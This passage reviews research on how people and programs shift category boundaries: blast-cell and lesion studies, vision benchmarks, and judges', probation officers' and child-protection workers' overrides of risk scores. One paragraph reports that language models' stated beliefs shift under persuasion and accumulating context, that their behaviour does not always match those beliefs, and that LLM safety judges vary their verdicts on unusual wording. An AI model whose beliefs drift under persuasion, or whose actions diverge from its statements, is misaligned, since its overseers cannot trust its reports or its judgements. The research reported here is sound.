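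In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked whether expertise protects people. Blast cells are abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukemia. The participants were 25 novices, who received some training first, and 21 medical professionals, mostly laboratory technologists. They judged images of cells while the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, once with feedback and once without.

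The professionals were 80% accurate and the novices 68%. With feedback, both groups became stricter as blast cells became rarer, though the professionals' criterion moved less. Professionals who reviewed over 1,000 blood smears a year still shifted, as did those who reviewed fewer than 500. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly, so the widening that Levari and colleagues found with dots did not clearly appear.

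People who had the feedback session first finished it with a strict criterion, suited to rare blast cells. They then began a session without feedback in which half the cells were blasts again. Both novices and professionals stayed strict, with no significant change between the first 60 and last 60 images of that phase. For a while at least, they behaved like a fixed classifier, keeping the same boundary even though blasts had become more common.

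Such habits can last beyond one session. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected over 300,000 judgments of skin lesions from 803 users of a medical labeling app. A set of images with few melanomas and full feedback made people stricter on the next set, and a set with many melanomas made them more lenient. The delay between the first two sets, which could be overnight, made no significant difference. Sets without feedback had no reliable effect on later ones.

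### How programs shift

Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a simple learning program would widen a rare category as people do. They trained a long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence and retains some information about earlier items, on 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. The labels depended on whether a number was above or below about one half. High numbers were as common as low ones in the first 500 examples and much rarer in the rest.

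When high numbers were rare in the test set, the network labeled only 61% of them high, but 99% of the numbers it labeled high were high. It had shifted toward the common category, the opposite of what people did in the dot studies. Albrecht and Spektor conclude that learning from a sequence is not enough to produce the human effect.

But the network received the correct label for every training example. People who receive the correct answer every time shift in the same direction as the network did, so feedback may explain the contrast better than any difference between people and programs. The network was also tiny, and a larger or different one might not behave the same way.

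Language models can take in new information while they work, but they don't always respond to it well. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted considerably after debate and persuasion, and that Claude Sonnet 4 was more prone to gradual shifts as it read and did research. The models' behavior did not always change with their stated beliefs. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), by contrast, most of the models judging whether content was safe kept their verdicts on a large majority of items after receiving relevant new context. They changed their verdicts more often on items with unusual wording. An agency that uses such a model therefore has to check whether the model's boundary moves when, and only when, it should.

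### What officials find out

Officials rarely learn the right answer after each decision, and they often hear about one kind of error more than another. In Wolfe's example of airport security, a screener who flags a bag soon finds out whether it held a weapon, because someone opens it, but a screener who lets a weapon through probably hears nothing. Similarly, if a caseworker records two strangers as a couple, they may complain, but a couple she records as single will probably keep quiet. If officials learn from the errors they hear about, she will come to apply "couple" more narrowly.

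A bail judge faces the opposite imbalance. Because of selective labels, she may hear of mistaken releases but not of needless detentions, so she has more reason to widen "high risk". A single notorious case may also sway her. These are predictions from the laboratory results, and Lyu and colleagues had not tested delayed or incomplete feedback. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, summary feedback after a whole block of trials had no reliable effect on the criterion, but all six relevant estimates came from one publication.

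Agencies could supply some of the missing feedback. Lyu and colleagues discuss mixing cases with known answers into an expert's normal work and immediately telling her how she did on them. Agencies could also tell people how common the category is. In earlier research that Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review, experts and novices both became stricter when researchers told them targets would be rare, even without feedback. A vague warning may not be enough, since Levari and colleagues' participants widened "blue" even after hearing that blue dots would become less common.

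These remedies suit categories with a fact to check, such as forged documents. In the dot experiment, the researchers decided where blue began, and people who received feedback converged on that definition. Feedback on "couple" would likewise teach caseworkers the agency's existing boundary. Their decisions would become more consistent, but if the agency's known answers classed strangers in a shelter as couples, the feedback would also train caseworkers to stop noticing the problem.

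The laboratory tasks also differ from an official's job. Most participants made hundreds of snap judgments with no written criteria and gave no reasons. An official with a file, a manual and a colleague to consult may be less susceptible to drift, though perhaps not when there are forty claims to finish by evening.

### Recognizing unfamiliar images

In all of these experiments, the mixture of items changed but the kind of item stayed the same. The shelter claim is a different problem because nobody had seen such a claim before. Laboratory comparisons of people and machines are closer to this problem when they use images unlike any that the people or machines have been exposed to.

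People used to be clearly better than programs at classifying such images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that even programs trained on much of the web would rarely have seen. One rebuilds a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures, and another covers it with overlapping shapes. Nineteen people viewed the images for two and a half seconds each and sorted them into 16 classes, such as dog, boat and chair. The best of 58 vision models matched or beat the best of these people. The models' performance varied widely, so the result does not extend to every program an agency might own.

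Models have also caught up with people at judging the shape of unfamiliar objects. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used trials with three images, two showing the same object from different angles and one showing a different object. The task was to pick out the different object. Some objects were chairs and tables, and others were computer-generated shapes with no name. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, over 300 people averaged 78.9 and a model called VGGT averaged 83.0, which is not a significant difference. VGGT had learned to estimate depth and camera position from several views of a scene, but had no training on this task. An older type of model, trained on single images, scored 28.5.

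People are still well ahead of models at some other kinds of recognition. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine local details into a whole picture. On the same 60 images, two people averaged 67%, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 30%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28% and GPT-5.5 18%. The gap depended on the type of image. Across the full test, people scored 89% on one type and the best model 18%, but on another type the best model led by 88% to 71%. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) found that models often misidentify objects that violate common associations. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a small and fairly old model, named the right class of object in 19% of such images.

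People and programs may fail on different cases even when their overall accuracy is similar. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) compared them on a test of how viewers group the parts of an image. People were right 72% of the time and a model called SigLIP 84%, but SigLIP agreed with people less (a kappa of 0.37) than people agreed with each other (0.49). GPT-5 was right 79% of the time and agreed with people more than SigLIP did, with a kappa of 0.47. An office might benefit from having both a person and a program look at an unfamiliar case, provided it can tell which one to believe.

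These tests measure recognition, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Li, Klein and colleagues chose distortions that change an image but not its correct label, so the correct label for a picture of a dog rebuilt from tiny pictures is still "dog". The dispute over breastfeeding photographs on Facebook was about what the ban on nudity should cover, and none of these tests measures judgments of that kind.

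## What happens when judges and probation officers override the score

Many judges and probation officers see a computed risk score before they decide a case. When they override it, they may be using information the score leaves out, or they may be adding variation unrelated to the person's actual risk. "High risk" is a predictive category, so researchers can check overrides against later arrests and missed court dates, provided they can correct for selective labels, the problem that these outcomes are observed only for people who were released.

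### Comparing a judge and a tool at the same release rate

The most detailed study is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2025. It covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A risk assessment tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations.

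The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or getting arrested again. Even so, counting the overrides that turned out badly would be a misleading measure of how well judges predict. A judge may agree with the tool about who is riskiest but override it because she accepts more or less risk, and so wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends.

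Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. In this invented example, the judge and the tool each release 80 of 100 defendants:

| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge and tool | 70 | 7 |
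| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the tool | 10 | 1 |
| Neither | 10 | 4 |

The judge's misconduct rate is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%, and the tool's is 8 out of 80, or 10%. When both release the same share of defendants, her overrides swap some defendants for others. She improves on the tool only if the people she releases against its ranking commit less misconduct than the people she detains in their place would have. This is the break-even condition applied to pairs of defendants.

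The court would never learn about the one case of misconduct in the third row, because the judge detained all ten of those defendants. To estimate such missing outcomes, the researchers used the fact that the court's judges rotate through shifts. Chance therefore largely determines which judge hears a case, and each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. If one judge releases everybody with a low score, her records show how the whole low-score group behaves, including people a stricter judge would have detained.

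Judges rarely release everyone. For each group of defendants below a cutoff score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for a range of cutoffs gave them the tool's misconduct rate at each release rate.

### Most judges did worse than the tool

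An estimated 90% of the judges had a higher misconduct rate than the tool would have had, and 10% had a lower one. On average, the judges' departures from the tool raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, which is 15% of the average rate. The 90% is an estimate because most judges' individual figures were too noisy to show which group they belonged to. But the differences between judges were partly consistent, since a judge's performance in the first half of her cases predicted her performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise.

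Angelova and colleagues also report that 69% of the judges did worse than a court that released people at random. This figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. Judges released 83% of defendants, so if both rates were exact, only about 9% of the detained would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, so chance could account for the gap between the two rates.

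The result for the tool is more robust. It hardly changed when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, or weighted each offense by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made cautious assumptions about the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. A more sophisticated machine-learning model outperformed 95% of judges. Most judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness, either. About a third produced smaller racial gaps in release than the tool, and judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer.

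These results support Grove and Meehl's suspicion that people depart from a formula too often. But the judges had little chance to find out anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore hardly tests the well-informed judge Alkhatib and Bernstein had in mind.

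### What the better judges did differently

To see what distinguished good judges from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the tool from the rest. They call the rest "high-skill", although this group can include judges who were probably somewhat worse than the tool. Compared with the tool, the high-skill group lowered misconduct by 1.5 points, and the other group raised it by 3.5.

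The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores. Both groups gave nearly the same weight to the facts the tool uses. Years of experience, political party and having a law degree made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the study does not establish why.

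The researchers then trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions using only the tool's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as most of Goldberg's clinical psychologists had done decades earlier. The better judges outperformed theirs, so they were probably making good use of information outside the tool's inputs.

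Some of that information was in the written report, which included the defendant's address, the details of the charge, and any warnings from pretrial staff about threats or mental illness. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult or flagged by staff for an aggravating factor, although both facts predicted misconduct. But adding the report's contents to the imitation model explained only about 1.0 of the weaker judges' 3.5 extra points. The model detected no pattern in the rest, as one would expect if these judges were inconsistent.

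Judges were inconsistent partly because they reacted to shocking cases, in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the crime was no evidence about the next defendant. But after a judge heard such a case, release rates fell by an average of 5.4 points over the following four shifts, mostly among defendants the tool rated safe to release. The weaker judges' rate fell by 5.6 points, while the better judges' rate did not change significantly. Misconduct among the people released hardly changed. Some judges had therefore widened "high risk" for a few shifts because of someone else's crime, much as people in the dot experiments widened "blue" because of the other dots.

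In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight than the weaker ones to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances when deciding whether to require money bail, and less to race. Their decisions were consistent with this. They were 9 points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 10 points less likely to set money bail.

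These orders make the better judges' success harder to interpret, because if treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, part of the judges' advantage may come from changing what defendants did rather than predicting it. Either way, the judges needed only better facts about the defendant, not a new boundary for "high risk". The study is good evidence that a minority of judges use private information well, but it does not show whether anyone revised a boundary.

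### A randomized trial in Dane County

The results of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favorable to human judgment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases, about 40% of the cases in the trial. At a first hearing, the judge could demand cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which requires no payment. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scored each person's risk from age and criminal history, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

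When the judge did not see the tool's recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them in just over 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendations increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points. When the two disagreed, the tool's recommendation was usually harsher than the judge's decision.

Randomization offers a way around selective labels. Suppose that 75 of every 100 people would commit no new crime on a signature bond. The true number is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of these people without the tool and 58 with it, she demands unnecessary bail from 15 and 17 of them, respectively. The difference would still be two if the true number were not 75. The researchers could therefore measure the tool's effect on unnecessary bail as well as on new crimes by people with signature bonds.

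They found no significant effect on either error or on the total. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reached a similar conclusion from the full trial. The tool did affect decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. But new criminal activity occurred in 28% of all cases with the tool and 27% without it, and the tool did not significantly affect missed court dates or days in jail.

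The tool never decided alone in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate what it would have recommended in every case. When the tool recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash bail, the researchers did not know how the person would have behaved on a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results the tool could have had. Even in the best case, the tool's decisions would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge's, with no clear reduction in missed crimes. The comparison of total errors was inconclusive, except among nonwhite defendants, for whom the tool did worse than the judge.

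The judge was clearly preferable to the tool if one unnecessary bail decision counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed crime. At lower weightings the data were inconclusive, and the tool was not clearly preferable at any weighting the researchers tried.

They also asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide each case. Its decisions also required unnecessary bail more often than the judge's did, without clearly missing fewer crimes. Llama 3 received only the tool's inputs, so it had no more information about unusual circumstances than the tool did. It is also well behind current models. For both reasons, its failure is weak evidence about what a current model could do with the whole file.

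### Why the two bail studies disagree

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | 62 judges | One judge or a small group |
| Choice | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Departures from the tool | 18% of cases | Just over 30% without seeing it |
| Tool's accuracy | Close to a modern machine-learning model | Apparently poor |
| Tool's threshold | Adjusted to each judge's release rate | As recommended, harsher than the judge |
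| Tool alone against the judge | Less misconduct than under 90% of judges | More unnecessary bail, total errors unclear |

The trial involved very few decision-makers. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the same judge deciding with and without the tool but also mention "judges", and Danser and colleagues refer to several "commissioners", the county's term for the officials who hold these hearings. In the mid-Atlantic city, about one judge in ten did better than the tool, so a study of a single judge there could have picked one of them by luck. That would have been unlikely, so it makes sense to look for other explanations.

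One possible explanation for the different results is that Dane County's judge was compared with a weaker tool. Danser and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, and the scores for new crime performed similarly. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool from its own cases and updated it several times. A judge of ordinary ability might do worse than the city's tool but as well as Dane County's tool.

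Danser and colleagues also estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would behave differently because of bail. This would help explain why the tool changed decisions but not outcomes. If bail rarely affects behavior, even a judge with perfect predictions could do little to prevent crime.

The studies also treat the threshold differently, which could produce opposite results even if the judges and tools were equally good. Suppose a judge and a tool rank 100 people in exactly the same order, and 25 of the 100 would commit a new crime on a signature bond:

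| | Judge | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| People who must pay bail | 20 | 35 |
| Bail for someone who would commit a crime | 10 | 14 |
| Unnecessary bail | 10 | 21 |
| Missed crimes | 15 | 11 |
| Total errors | 25 | 32 |

The tool makes more errors than the judge only because it recommends bail for more people. Angelova and colleagues would adjust its threshold until it recommended bail for 20 people, as the judge did, and would then find no difference. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the tool's recommendations without adjusting the threshold. Their comparison shows what would happen if the county let the tool decide, but it cannot establish that the judge was better at identifying risky people. If the threshold were the only difference, the tool should have missed fewer crimes than the judge. The trial showed no clear sign of this, though the estimates don't rule it out.

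A judge who is right that the tool is too harsh can correct it case by case, but Dane County could get much of the same benefit by raising the threshold. This would revise the boundary for everyone, including people whose cases go to a less careful judge. But if the judge is better than the tool at identifying which particular people are safe, no change of threshold could replace her judgment.

### Overrides in probation

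Probation and parole officers supervise people convicted of crimes who live in the community. A tool adds up points for factors such as criminal history, employment and drug use, and assigns a risk level, which helps determine how closely the officer supervises the person. An officer who disagrees can change the level. Most of these people remain free whatever their level, so researchers can see who gets arrested again and check whether the original or the adjusted level predicted rearrest better.

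The original risk level is usually more accurate than the one an officer replaces it with. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight tools. Among people whose level an officer had changed, the AUC was .674 for the original level and .593 for the new one, where .5 is no better than guessing. The 95% intervals, .638 to .711 and .540 to .646, overlap slightly.

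Officers mostly use overrides to raise a person's risk level. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers changed the level of 15.4% of them, and 94.1% of the changes were increases. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Orton and colleagues mention that physical incapacity can be a good reason to lower a high scorer's level. This resembles Meehl's broken leg, but so few changes were reductions that such cases can account for only a small share of overrides.

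Overrides can also make predictions less accurate when most of them are lenient. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) reviews a Canadian study by Guay and Parent in which 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and the AUC among the people affected also fell.

Cohen and colleagues' own study is the largest of these, with 259,571 people under US federal supervision. Officers overrode the tool for 10.6% of them, nearly always upward. The results depended on the type of override:

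| Type of override | People | AUC before | AUC after | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offenses | 12,321 | .66 | .51 | 13.6% |
| Other policies | 1,931 | .63 | .60 | 23.8% |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | .67 | .63 | 15.0% |
| All overrides | 27,480 | .67 | .56 | 15.0% |

The policy on sex offenses harmed prediction the most. It let officers move people convicted of these offenses to the highest level regardless of their scores, and 93% of the people overridden under it ended up there. The policy was closer to a boundary revision than to a series of individual exceptions because it changed how officers treated a whole class of people. Its results show that a revision can predict worse than officers' case-by-case exceptions.

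The arrest rate is better evidence of this than the AUC of .51. Only 13.6% of this group had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study, most of whom the tool had placed at the two lowest levels. The AUC alone doesn't prove it, because when nearly everyone in a group has the same level, nearly every pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUC will be close to .5 even if the whole group belongs at that level.

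Overrides also weakened the prediction of sexual reoffending in Schmidt and colleagues' study of 388 young people in Canada, which Cohen and colleagues review. This finding bears on a defense of the policy, since a defender could argue that it was meant to prevent sexual offenses and that a count of all arrests might obscure them. Cohen and colleagues do acknowledge doubts about how well general tools predict reoffending by people convicted of sex offenses.

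Discretionary overrides, which officers had to justify in writing, reduced the AUC only from .67 to .63. Officers most often cited substance abuse (25% of these cases), followed by mental health problems (14%). Overrides are meant to add facts that the tool lacks, but the federal tool already has a section on substance abuse, so an officer who raises someone's level because of drug use may be counting the same fact twice.

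### When a raised level changes the outcome

In these comparisons, raising someone's supervision level may change the outcome used to judge the override. Bail studies largely avoid this problem, though a judge who detains someone hides what that person would have done if released. Suppose an officer correctly sees that a man with a low score is about to return to crime, raises his level, and prevents it by visiting him every week. The records will show a low score, a raised level and no arrest, so her override will look like a mistake. Closer supervision may also uncover offenses that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, making an unnecessary override look justified.

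Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that good supervision explains their results. They point out that the overall arrest rate among overridden people is 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. But the two rates must match, because they count the same arrests of the same people. The comparison can't show how many arrests there would have been if the officers had not changed the levels.

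A study of parole in Georgia suggests that overrides could have a substantial effect. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, examined 8,352 people whose scores were close to a boundary between two levels of supervision. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them. Within three years, 55% of the people whose level an officer had raised were arrested again, compared with 62% of those whose officer followed the tool. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that raising the level reduced the arrest rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points. Lowering the level had no significant effect, so officers may have saved time on those cases without causing more crime.

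Assamidanov and Powell think the benefit of raising a level may be larger than they estimated, because officers presumably chose people they considered dangerous. However, the people they chose had fewer past arrests for drug and property offenses than other parolees, though more convictions for violence. Officers may have been worried about how serious a new crime would be rather than how likely it was. When the researchers took criminal history into account, their estimate fell from 8.0 points to 6.0, and accounting for differences missing from the records might reduce it further. They describe the assignment of parolees to officers as random, but that does not remove this problem, because their main analysis compares people whose scores officers chose to override with people whose scores they did not.

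If the Georgia estimates are right, they could change how we read the federal results. Adding the estimated reduction of 5.2 to 8.0 points back to the 15.0% arrest rate among overridden people gives 20% to 23%, which is above the average of 18.9%. The officers would have been right to see these people as riskier than average. But arrests were far more common in the Georgia study, so it may be fairer to compare proportions. The estimated reduction there was roughly 8% to 13% of the arrest rate, and a proportional reduction in the federal group would mean that 16% to 17% of overridden people would have had a new arrest under their original levels, which is still below average.

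An agency could run an experiment to separate officers' ability to predict arrests from the effect of their overrides. Officers would record every override they wanted to make in borderline cases, and the agency would put a randomly chosen half of them into effect. Arrests in the other half would show whether the officers had identified people at higher risk, and the difference in arrests between the halves would show how the extra supervision affected them.

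## What happens when child-protection workers disagree with the score

Child-protection agencies use risk scores too, and when their staff disagree with the scores, they have a better record than most judges and probation officers do. In the United States, teachers, doctors, police officers and neighbors report suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline. Agencies call each report a referral. They cannot visit every family, so staff must decide quickly which referrals to investigate. Some agencies now show staff a risk score, usually from 1 to 20, but let them investigate a family with a low score or decline to investigate one with a high score.

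### A fault in Allegheny County's scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its Family Screening Tool in August 2016. For each child, the first version estimated the risk that a court would remove the child from home and the risk that somebody would report the child again. It converted each risk to a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker the highest score for any child in the referral. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the tool also displayed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

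The county later discovered that the tool had often used the wrong inputs. Some database queries returned zero when the records contained other values, so a family with several earlier referrals might appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether workers could tell when a score was wrong. They calculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker saw. They left out referrals that the law required the county to investigate, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

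If workers had simply followed the tool, they would have investigated families with similar displayed scores at similar rates. In fact, the rates differed widely among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15:

| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Families investigated | Investigated families who then received services |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| All others | About 30% | 15% |

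The last column suggests that workers were right to worry about the families whose risk the tool had understated. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that the investigators who visited these families did not see the score, so they could not have been copying it.

Workers also coped well when the tool failed to display a flag. They investigated about the same share of the families who should have been flagged whatever score they saw, even when the removal score shown was more than 12 points too low.

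The evidence about mistaken flags is weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged families, but 57% of those flagged by mistake. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted only 41 referrals with mistaken flags in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up with a similar title, so chance could easily account for the nine-point gap. They also found hints that workers investigated families flagged by mistake more often than similar families without a flag, and that these investigations led to services less often. If real, this would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a program's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance.

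### What the workers could see

Throughout this period, workers could still read the correct records in the county's database. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who saw a low score beside a long history of referrals could tell that something was wrong without needing a new idea of what puts a child in danger.

The fault also came from a data error, not from a new kind of case. With the right inputs, the same program would have given these families higher scores. The shelter program, by contrast, had correct inputs and still gave the wrong answer. The Allegheny study is good evidence that people can catch errors in a program's data, but it provides little evidence about whether they can recognize a case nobody foresaw.

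The follow-up gives some evidence that workers noticed more than missing records. The displayed score was too low in 5,836 of the 10,946 referrals, too high in 2,652 and correct in 2,458, although most of the errors were small. Fogliato and colleagues compared families with the same correct score and found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score had been too low. The odds that an investigation led the county to open or reopen a case were about 2.8 times as high. The families whose displayed scores were too low seem to have been at greater risk than the correct score indicated, and workers seem to have noticed this from the call or other records.

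However, the errors did not occur at random, so the families they affected may have differed in other ways. The researchers also calculated the correct scores later, after some details had changed, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator. An investigation might have uncovered facts that raised the correct score, making the displayed one look too low in hindsight. The researchers thought such changes were unlikely to affect scores much.

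Selective labels are a more serious problem. The county offers services only after an investigation, so this outcome can't be observed for families who weren't investigated. The outcome is also a decision by agency staff. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) used a similar measure, counting a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2019), which campaigns against needless investigations and removals, calls "opened for services" a euphemism for putting a family under the agency's control.

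### A randomized trial with hospital records

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) measured the effect of a similar tool in a large Colorado county using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates a family. Their trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Staff could see the score for a randomly chosen half of households. A household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again.

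Teams of about five people met on weekday mornings to discuss new referrals. One member read the caller's account aloud, others looked up records, and somebody opened the score if it was available. The whole team then had to agree on whether to investigate. The score, which had an AUC of 0.76, estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

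Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17 in the other group. The p-value was 0.068, so a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. The researchers combined injuries with five other kinds of visit, including avoidable emergency visits and those involving drugs or alcohol, into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (p = 0.046), and all six kinds of visit were less common.

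Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes before the trial but chose how to combine them into an index later. Other ways of combining them gave similar results, though one was only marginally significant. When a team tried to open a score but the system was temporarily unavailable, the children did about as well as those in the control group, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference. The benefit is probably real, but a second trial of the same kind would make it much more certain.

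### Using the score without following it

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score. They were no more likely to investigate children with high scores when they could see those scores. Either way, the share they investigated hardly varied from the lowest scores to the highest.

But teams with the score made better choices about which children to investigate. The children they chose not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than those the other teams didn't investigate, by 0.06 standard deviations. Random assignment had given both groups a similar mix of children, so the teams with the score had probably investigated more of the children in danger. This estimate is also uncertain, but another measure supports it. Investigators found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the group with scores and 6% in the control group.

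A score can improve even decisions that do not follow it. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The teams' notes offer some support for this. When the score was available, the share of notes that mentioned other children or custody arrangements rose by 4.1 percentage points, and the share with words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" rose by 4.3 points.

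Nearly all of the benefit came from complex referrals, which the researchers identified in three ways. The last two columns give the score's effect on the harm index, in standard deviations:

| Sign of complexity | Share of children | Effect without the sign | Effect with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in the team's notes | 52% | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Discussion of at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
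| Recent hospital visit of a type linked to maltreatment | 16% | 0.00 | −0.32 |

A complex referral is not necessarily novel. Over half of the children had notes that expressed uncertainty, and a single question mark was enough to count. Hospital visits also cannot fall much among children who rarely go, so even a uniform improvement in decisions would show up mostly among children with more visits. That probably explains part of the large effect in the last row.

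### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the algorithm made the decisions, partly because state law sometimes requires an investigation of a child with a low score. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated the results of a simple rule using children in the control group:

1. Rank the children by score and select the top 30%, the same share that the teams investigated.
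2. If the team and the rule agree about a child, use the child's actual hospital record.
3. If the team investigated but the rule would not have, assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
4. If the rule would have investigated but the team did not, subtract an assumed benefit from the child's recorded harm, without going below zero hospital visits. Repeat this with larger and smaller benefits.

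Here is an invented example with 100 children:

| Who would investigate | Children | Recorded hospital visits | Estimated visits under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both team and rule | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Only the team | 20 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the rule | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Neither | 50 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 32 |

In the third row, eight children had at least one visit, and the example assumes that an investigation would have prevented one visit for each of them. The second row favors the rule because it assumes that the team's investigations prevented nothing. If they had prevented five visits, those visits would have happened under the rule, and its total would be 37.

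This method gives the best result the rule could have achieved for any assumed benefit of an investigation. It cannot show whether the rule is better than a team without the score, because its assumptions guarantee that the rule will look at least as good. But children whose cases went to teams with the score suffered less harm than in the rule's best case, unless an investigation reduced harm by at least one standard deviation. That is about twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children, so it is not very realistic.

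According to the paper's summary, people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the gap between the teams and the rule's best case was not statistically significant. The estimate also assumes that an investigation helps every child equally. The rule uses only a score for foster-care risk, not what the caller said, so the trial cannot rule out that a program that took the allegation into account would do much better.

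A more direct check is how children with the highest score, 20, fared when the team did not investigate. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, these children later had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams saw the score and still chose not to investigate, the children had only about 0.1 more. The difference between the groups has a p-value of 0.070 and depends on a small number of children. Requiring teams to investigate every 20 might have helped the control group considerably, but would have added little for teams that already had the score.

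### Where the score changed decisions

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in a second randomized trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors received a risk score along with the usual records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

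In Northampton, the score shifted decisions in the direction it indicated, at least at the top of the scale, while in Colorado it helped teams choose among children with similar scores. One reason may be that the Colorado teams were choosing whom to investigate, whereas the Northampton supervisors also influenced what happened to a child afterwards.

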